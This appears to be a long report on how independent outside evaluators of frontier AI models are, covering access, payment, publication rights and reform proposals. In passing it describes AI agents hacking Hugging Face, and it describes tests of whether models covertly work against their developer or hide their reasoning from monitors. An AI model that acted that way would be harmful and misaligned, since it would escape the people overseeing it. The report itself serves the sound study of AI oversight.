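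The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. METR needs tasks that a computer can grade as passed or failed, and real research is messier. Naam acknowledges that METR knows about this problem and is working on it. But the companies could watch their models at work in a way that METR couldn't, and their published figures made AI look less capable. Like Epic's critics, the companies were asking how well the system works in practice, but in this case the outside test gave the more favorable result.

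Insiders can also find problems that outsiders have no opportunity to look for. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone testing the public product would have found the filters working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

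Anthropic later became stricter about its own threshold too. Rodriguez reports that in a filing for its share sale, the company said it had now crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected of its next models. In August its public position had been more reassuring than METR's, but the filing went further than METR's review of that report, which had called it only plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold.

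### Which reports get an outside review

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often developers' reports are wrong. Anthropic invited METR in, and a company that expected a damaging review would be less likely to do that. Suppose 30 of every 100 developers' reports are seriously misleading, and companies invite a reviewer for half of the sound reports but only a tenth of the misleading ones. Reviewers would then see 35 sound reports and three misleading ones, so they would find problems in about 8% of the reports they read, rather than the true 30%.

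Outside researchers who choose which products to test can cause the opposite error. They have more reason to test a product that clinicians complain about, and journals may prefer to publish failures. The Epic study became famous because the gap was so large. If other hospitals had checked their software and found that it performed as advertised, few people would have heard about it.

The cases are more useful for showing where a favourable report can go wrong. Epic's figures depended on the cutoff time for measurement. Anthropic's survey results depended on whose answers the company checked, and the impression its August report gave depended on how the company described a number just below two. A reviewer could look for these problems in another company's report without knowing how common they are.

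How easily a reviewer can check a claim about an AI system depends on who holds the records. Michigan's researchers could test Epic's model on their own hospital's patients, but a sceptic who wanted to repeat METR's work would have to ask Anthropic for the data.

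## How independent outside AI evaluators are in practice

None of the evaluators working inside AI companies in autumn 2026 was fully independent, because the companies chose them, gave them access and could remove material from their reports. But some were much more independent than others.

Most of these arrangements came after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Later that month the leading American developers signed a one-page accord with the White House that included independent evaluation but didn't specify how the reviews should work.

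### Selection

A developer that chooses its evaluator can get a biased verdict even if no evaluator has a stake. In the error model of bias and noise, outsiders' scores were right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose this spread arises because some outsiders are reliably lenient and others reliably harsh. A developer that knows which are which and hires the most lenient of five will get a score about 23 points too high, since the highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That error is larger than the 15-point bias assumed for insiders. If the developer's guesses about leniency correlate at only 0.5 with the actual scores, the error is still about 12 points.

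Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have chosen their evaluators well. Both picked METR, which had criticised Anthropic's risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI also signed with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls all four of OpenAI's choices good, although he thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

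A company can also decide not to invite an evaluator back. Researchers were already worried about this in 2024. An open letter that year, described in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), asked companies to let independent reviewers decide who gets access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, even if nobody says so.

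METR relies heavily on invitations from AI companies. It lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, and labels 19 of them as partnerships with the companies concerned. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

### Payment and other business

Anthropic will directly fund the first outside evaluator it chose, the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is doing this because the work is urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that the two companies each committed at least $1 billion over five years.

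An evaluator's fee may matter less than its other business with the developer. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture is big enough to manage without Anthropic's evaluation fees, but a report that Claude was unsafe would make it harder for Accenture to sell services built on Claude.

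On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". It said that evaluators should not:

- belong to frontier AI companies or answer to them
- do other significant business with them
- accept any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

Accenture clearly seems to fail the second condition. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because it allows a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee. Polluting plants in Gujarat could pay their auditors this way under the old audit system, and the auditors still had reason to be lenient, because a plant could hire someone else next time.

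Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's own criteria for independence as owning no part of the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A business partner could meet both criteria and still lose sales if its report on Anthropic were unfavourable.

METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It relies on donations, which it says cannot come from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it could probably keep operating without any one company's goodwill. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rules limit the influence of money but don't cover friendships or shared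 beliefs, which may be part of the critics' concern.

METR does not make public everything about its funding and its relationships with AI companies. It sorts information, including information on these ties, into six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). However, it promises that if it can't resolve a conflict of interest, it will disclose the conflict in the relevant assessment.

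Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's own staff monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

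### Access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave METR the broadest access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other work, can't see what the team is doing.

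Anthropic puts its evaluators in three tiers. METR is in the highest, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

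1. Training did not reward models for working covertly against OpenAI's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so.
3. Models have not tried it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did plan it, its reasoning would be detectable.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI gives Apollo access only for the agreed claims, models and time periods, and may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say which questions it was unable to answer. METR has more freedom within its part of the programme, where it sets its own priorities in looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

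The main terms of four arrangements are:

| Evaluator | Contact with staff | Publication | Disclosure of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | Needs approval | Not announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Pre-approved staff | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
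| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer pilot | Some technical staff | Broad summary only | None |

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may well do so, but the terms in November were much closer to those of a contractor with a defined task than to an employee's.

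### Publication rights

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. The Reuters report, which The Indian Express carried, appeared a few days before Anthropic announced METR's terms.

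Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of Reuters' account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its talks, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, only redacting confidential information as usual, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These answers are compatible with much of what Reuters' sources said, since a company can demand the right to approve a new evaluator's reports while trusting an old one, or redact so heavily that it doesn't need approval rights.

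The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who works at one developer this year could take its secrets to a rival the next. But the details a rival would want are often the ones that show how dangerous a model is. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from its November report.

METR's terms with AI companies have improved over time, though not steadily. It used to submit some reports to companies for approval. After its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR employee, listed the kinds of material missing from the public report and said the redactions hadn't affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies, none of which had a right to approve it. But any company could withdraw without public notice before agreeing to the use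 of its private information, so readers can't tell whether one left because the results looked bad.

A pilot review at OpenAI in July and August had stricter terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, but METR and Redwood Research could publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

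The best evidence that needing access affects evaluators comes from METR and Redwood Research themselves. To investigate the Hugging Face hack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

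The evaluators disclosed this honestly, and their motive was partly public-spirited, since a harsh report that ended all future access could leave everyone less informed. But wanting to be invited back still gave them a stake in what they wrote, and outsiders cannot tell how much it softened the report. The evaluators may not know either, since people tend to underestimate their own bias.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

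In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had parted ways with them over allegations that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes this report and OpenAI's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

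Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to their contacts with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

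OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It didn't say what the breach was.

Outsiders can't establish who is right, because only OpenAI has seen the results of its investigation, and both the company and the three researchers have reputations to defend. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR the following month.

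The dismissals may make evaluation harder even if OpenAI had good reason for them. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak said to METR can't tell which conversations are safe, so the easiest course is to avoid the evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, which CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also reports. Balesni has an obvious interest in saying so, but we would expect such fear after unexplained dismissals.

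### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

Evaluators can request only the records they know about, which is partly why they need employees. Suppose OpenAI switches off a monitoring system for a week to save money, and that week's log is in a separate folder. An evaluator who reads every file in the main folder will find nothing wrong, but an engineer could mention the missing week. Von Arx similarly said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

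Apollo can talk freely only with OpenAI staff on an approved list. It can suggest names for the list, but OpenAI decides who is on it. If someone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee therefore can't quietly report a problem to Apollo unless OpenAI has already approved her.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can prove it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects the company from false rumours, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would learn something from the refusal, but much less than from the claim itself.

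Employees have complained for years about restrictions on speaking. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter, quoted in The Hill, saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but their employers. Six signed anonymously. The September letter on embedded evaluators also asked for protection from retaliation.

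### Past and future jobs

Evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small group of people. Korbak worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research when they led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning. Both then moved to OpenAI. People also move the other way, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes.

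A former employee knows where a company is likely to hide its problems or may have overlooked them, but may be gentler with old colleagues. The hope of a future job could influence an evaluator more, because the company can still offer one. METR's founder, Barnes, says in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in some related fields. He worries that AI companies are hiring the experts best placed to criticise them.

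There is little direct evidence of how the prospect of a job at an AI company affects evaluators' reports. An ambitious evaluator could hold back criticism to please a future employer, or publish a sharp analysis to impress one, and AI companies have hired some of their more thoughtful critics.

### New York's compulsory audits

AI companies have mostly invited outside evaluators voluntarily, so they can stop inviting them. A legal duty would remove that choice, and New York City already imposes one for a different kind of AI, software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

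The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If the tool advances 50% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 42/50, or 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The city's rules define independence fairly strictly. An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't be employed by the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

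*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it.

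Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fairly unbiased, or because employers with poor results stopped using the tool or decided that they didn't need an audit after all. The published results are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with people working under the law, reports that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

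In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

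Complaints were likely to be rare because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software rejected them. The Comptroller's auditors did better partly because they looked for problems, and neither the employers nor the city department had hired them. The law shows that a strict definition of an independent auditor achieves little if companies can decide, unchecked, whether they need an audit.

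European rules come closer to requiring outside evaluation of the most powerful AI models. Fortune notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. But even a government evaluator may depend on others for access. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need AI companies' money, but until October 2026 the US government blocked it from testing American models early, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

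### What outsiders gain from their verdicts

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still have a stake in what it finds. Alarming reports attract attention and may lead donors who worry about catastrophic AI to give more. METR said its new $71 million would fund, among other things, work on tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes that work look more urgent. A finding of no change would have been just as useful to the public, but it might have given donors less reason to fund further research.

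Dependence on one donor could have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists an October 2026 grant of about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, which funds research into AI risks. Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving has influenced Epoch's results. But an organisation that gets much of its money from one funder has reason to study the questions that interest that funder, even if it answers them impartially.

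Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators choose how to frame their questions and findings. If an AI agent completes half of a set of day-long programming tasks, one evaluator might report that it can do a day's work unaided, and another that it fails half the time. Both would be accurate, so rechecking the data wouldn't reveal whether either evaluator had chosen the framing to suit a donor or developer.

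METR doesn't seem to always want to alarm people. Its first trial found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But a few well-known results can't rule out a smaller bias, and METR could also gain a reputation for surprising people, whether with alarming or reassuring results.

METR's donors may reward alarming results, but its need for access to AI companies' models gives it a reason to soften its findings. These pressures may partly cancel out, although nobody has measured either. Accenture has much less reason to report alarming results, because it profits when its clients trust Claude. Its reputation would suffer if it approved a model that then caused a disaster, but the same risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts.

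## Methods that make an evaluation more independent

An evaluator can misjudge an AI system because it has a stake in the answer or because it doesn't know enough. Even when it is right, readers may be unable to check its report. These faults need different remedies. For example, an evaluator chosen by lot and paid by the state could still miss a problem that only a hospital's coders see. Full access to a company's records wouldn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job there.

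### Blinding and fixed criteria

Blinding is often the easiest way to keep raters' stake in the outcome from affecting their ratings. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM Team had 189 educators role-play lessons with pairs of unnamed AI models, and 206 experts then judged which model had supported the learner better. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro won 73.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The experts' opinion of Google can't easily explain this result. But Google ran the test, and blinding the raters didn't limit its control over the choice of rival models, the tasks or the decision to publish.

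Blinding also fails if judges recognise the source, as the trained writers may have done with the first round of AI passages. An evaluator can check for this by asking judges to guess the source after they finish rating.

Fixing the criteria beforehand keeps a judge from seeing the results and then picking whichever measure suits her. Suppose an AI scribe has no effect, and a hospital looks at ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In an assessment programme described in UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, assessors lock the clinical scenarios, expected responses and scoring rules before they see any output. The applicant can correct facts but has no control over the ratings.

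*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators record a full plan before testing begins, document any later change, and report planned tests separately from later exploration. Reporting exploration separately seems better than forbidding it, because evaluators should follow up anything odd they notice.

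Fixing criteria early doesn't make them good. Ontario's purchasing agency gave 4% of the marks to the accuracy of the scribes' notes, and that weight would have been no better if the agency had recorded it a year in advance. The agency might have chosen a better weight if it had shown the draft plan to doctors and patients.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

In the earlier example, a developer that hires the most lenient of five evaluators gets a score about 23 points too high. If someone else picks one of the five at random, the average error falls to zero. This removes the bias from shopping around, but a single evaluator's score will still typically be off by about 20 points. Averaging the scores of two randomly chosen evaluators would reduce the typical error to about 14 points, at twice the price.

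Random assignment also needs a large pool of similar evaluators, which Gujarat had. If only two organisations can test whether a model deceives its developer, a lottery between them achieves little. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a committee first identify the evaluators qualified for a job, then choose among them by rotation or competitive bids. The company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

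Paying evaluators from a common pool addresses their wish to please a paying client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund, starting with the members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If the fund is voluntary, however, companies can stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

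The researchers would make the fees compulsory, like those that American public companies pay to the body overseeing their auditors. The fund would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Several of the researchers belong to evaluation organisations that might receive this money, although the same rules would stop those organisations from choosing their own clients.

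Paying evaluators from a pooled fund doesn't affect their other income. Accenture would profit from selling services built on Claude even if the state paid for its evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

Future jobs need a separate rule. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for cooling-off periods, so that people would have to wait before moving from a company to its auditor or the reverse. This would reduce the supply of evaluators in a field that already has few, and a long wait would probably deter some people from becoming evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also suggest rotating evaluators, because repeated work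 at one company can make them too comfortable there. Rotation wasn't enough in Gujarat, where the old audit system already required it. Rotation also removes evaluators just as they have learned their way around the company.

### Access, interviews and protected channels

Even with these rules in place, an evaluator needs access to learn about the AI system. Charnock and colleagues propose, as a benchmark, that embedded evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior staff get for similar risk assessments. Stating this in a contract in advance makes it harder for the company to restrict access once a review starts going badly. The contract can't list every record the evaluator will need, because the evaluator doesn't know at the start which ones will matter.

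Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitrator settle disputes over access to evidence, and the decision would bind both sides. A company that refused a request would have to suggest another way to answer the same question. If the company still didn't provide the evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. This rule is useful because a company might otherwise do better by withholding a damaging file than by handing it over.

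The organisation that uses a system may not have the records needed to evaluate it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own software, and failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete data on time. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share what they know with whoever evaluates a deployed system.

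An evaluator can have access to information without controlling the test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya's institute ran the models itself. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but relied on others for computing power, funding or model access had at most partial independence. A developer that gives an evaluator free computing time can presumably also decline to renew it.

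Interviews fill gaps in documents only if staff feel able to talk. With an approved list of interviewees, like Apollo's at OpenAI, the company knows exactly who spoke. An evaluator could instead draw 30 names at random from a list of 300 engineers and ask all of them the same questions. If the report then mentions a monitoring system that someone switched off, managers can't easily tell who mentioned it, and nobody had to volunteer. The evaluator has to hold 30 interviews, most of which will yield nothing new. The method protects staff less when only two people could have known the fact.

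Some staff will only speak through a channel that the company can't monitor, and they need a promise that the company won't punish them for using it. Evaluators need a similar promise that the company won't sue them or cut off their access for good-faith testing, which is usually called a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to auditors who follow established good practice. An engineer with a grudge can also use a protected channel to make a false claim, so the evaluator still has to look for a log that confirms what staff report.

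### Publication, redactions and a second team

A right to publish does little to make an evaluator independent if the company can secretly remove the important parts. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft, but gives them no authority to hide poor performance. It also tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions. This reveals no company secrets, but readers still have to take the evaluator's word for it, as they do with METR's November report on Anthropic.

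Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving different readers different versions of an evaluation report. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, a hospital using the model would get the findings relevant to its use, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it found and what limits apply. At least one body outside the company could then compare the public statement with the full report, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

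The strongest check is for another team to repeat the work. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the common fund for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Someone has to preserve the version of the model that the first team tested so that the second team can test the same one.

Repeating a test exactly catches invented or careless results, but not a bad method. Rerunning Epic's analysis of its sepsis model would presumably have produced the same figures. The Michigan researchers learned more because they stopped counting the scores at a different time. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between outside assessments that confirm a developer's results and those that add an independent method.

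Secrecy about the questions is another obstacle to repeated testing, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to answer them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The parties approved the code for the test, and the hardware verified that this was the code running.
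2. Encrypted questions and Google's model then entered a sealed computing environment on Google's side.
3. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers from its own test alone.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Google didn't see the questions in advance, and the evaluators never received the model itself. PySyft, the software used for the test, took nearly a decade to develop, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

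The name could mislead, because both evaluators knew they were testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the method would not have removed any stake an evaluator had in Google's success. It protects the questions and the model, which works well against contaminated tests but does not correct for a biased evaluator.

### AEF-1 and the frontier auditing proposal

AEF-1 is a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, drew up in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. SecureBio, which helped write it, groups its own practices under five headings from the standard:

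- Access and resources: evaluators get enough of both, and state in their report if they didn't.
- Conflicts of interest: they disclose funding and other ties, and never accept money that depends on the result.
- Analytic autonomy: they choose the methods and control the analysis and writing.
- Transparency: they describe the tests, the model versions and the results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
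- Sensitive information: they withhold dangerous or proprietary details, but not unfavourable findings.

According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators should at minimum be free to put any question to the model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. The standard also covers computing power and time. It prohibits anyone from evaluating a company in which they or an immediate family member directly holds equity.

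AEF-1 allows developers to pay their evaluators. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. The standard binds only the evaluators who adopt it, and they may not be able to get what it calls for. SecureBio controls what its public reports say, but for its work with Anthropic it currently needs permission to publish one. Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 is written for evaluators who already have access to a model, so it can't help those whom no company invites.

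A more ambitious proposal, from Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, would have auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They want cooling-off periods, disclosure of all the auditors' financial relationships, and standard contracts that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted one. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

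The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2 requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at Levels 3 and 4. This grading would have been useful for Anthropic's February risk report, where METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence.

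The proposal is weakest on how auditors would be paid. It calls for an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but it doesn't choose one. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they could gain from a rule requiring more audits. AVERI, where Brundage works, takes donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune.

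### State laws in Illinois and California

Unlike California, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year, starting in 2028 under its law SB 315. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no authority to decide who qualifies. The auditors' independence therefore depends largely on how strictly Illinois applies "financially independent". An auditor that relies on one developer for a large annual fee isn't very financially independent of that developer, even if it owns no shares in it.

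California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency for recognition as independent verifiers. They have to show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but, unlike California, won't have a list of approved ones. Either state could fill its gap by copying the other. New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that someone would also have to check whether companies were complying.

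### Letting insurers judge

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that licensed verifiers will be too lenient as long as developers select and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, which would give the evaluator a stake in being right rather than require an evaluator with no stake.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. Covering that risk costs an insurer $10 million a year on average. An insurer that favours the developer by estimating the chance at 0.2% might charge only $2 million, and would lose $8 million a year on average. One that exaggerates the danger will lose the customer to a competitor. An insurer may also care more about safety than its clients do. The Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours,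 and a company that insures the whole street has a reason to pay for that protection, while the homeowner has little.

But insurers learn slowly from rare disasters. The insurer that charged too little would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim, and its managers would seem to have judged the risk well all that time. It also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about the part of a catastrophe that would exceed its capital. And insurers care about losses that someone can claim for. If software recorded a patient's visit and she never found out, she may have been wronged, but no insurer would have to pay.

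Insurers also need the information that evaluators struggle to get. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk without developing ways to verify what clients told them. Some insurers would rather withdraw from covering AI, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

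AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, a variant that solves part of the capital problem. Investors buy a bond, and their money is held in a separate account as collateral, which they lose if a defined disaster happens. This guarantees that the money is available, but only up to the size of the bond. Someone still has to judge the risk and decide whether the disaster fits the definition.

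Insurance seems more useful as a reason to commission audits than as a replacement for them. An insurer that has to pay for mistakes would have a stronger motive than a developer to choose an accurate auditor.

### Putting opposed stakes to work

Opposing biases cancel out only if they are about the same size, which is hard to know. Having opponents agree on a test is often safer than averaging their opinions.

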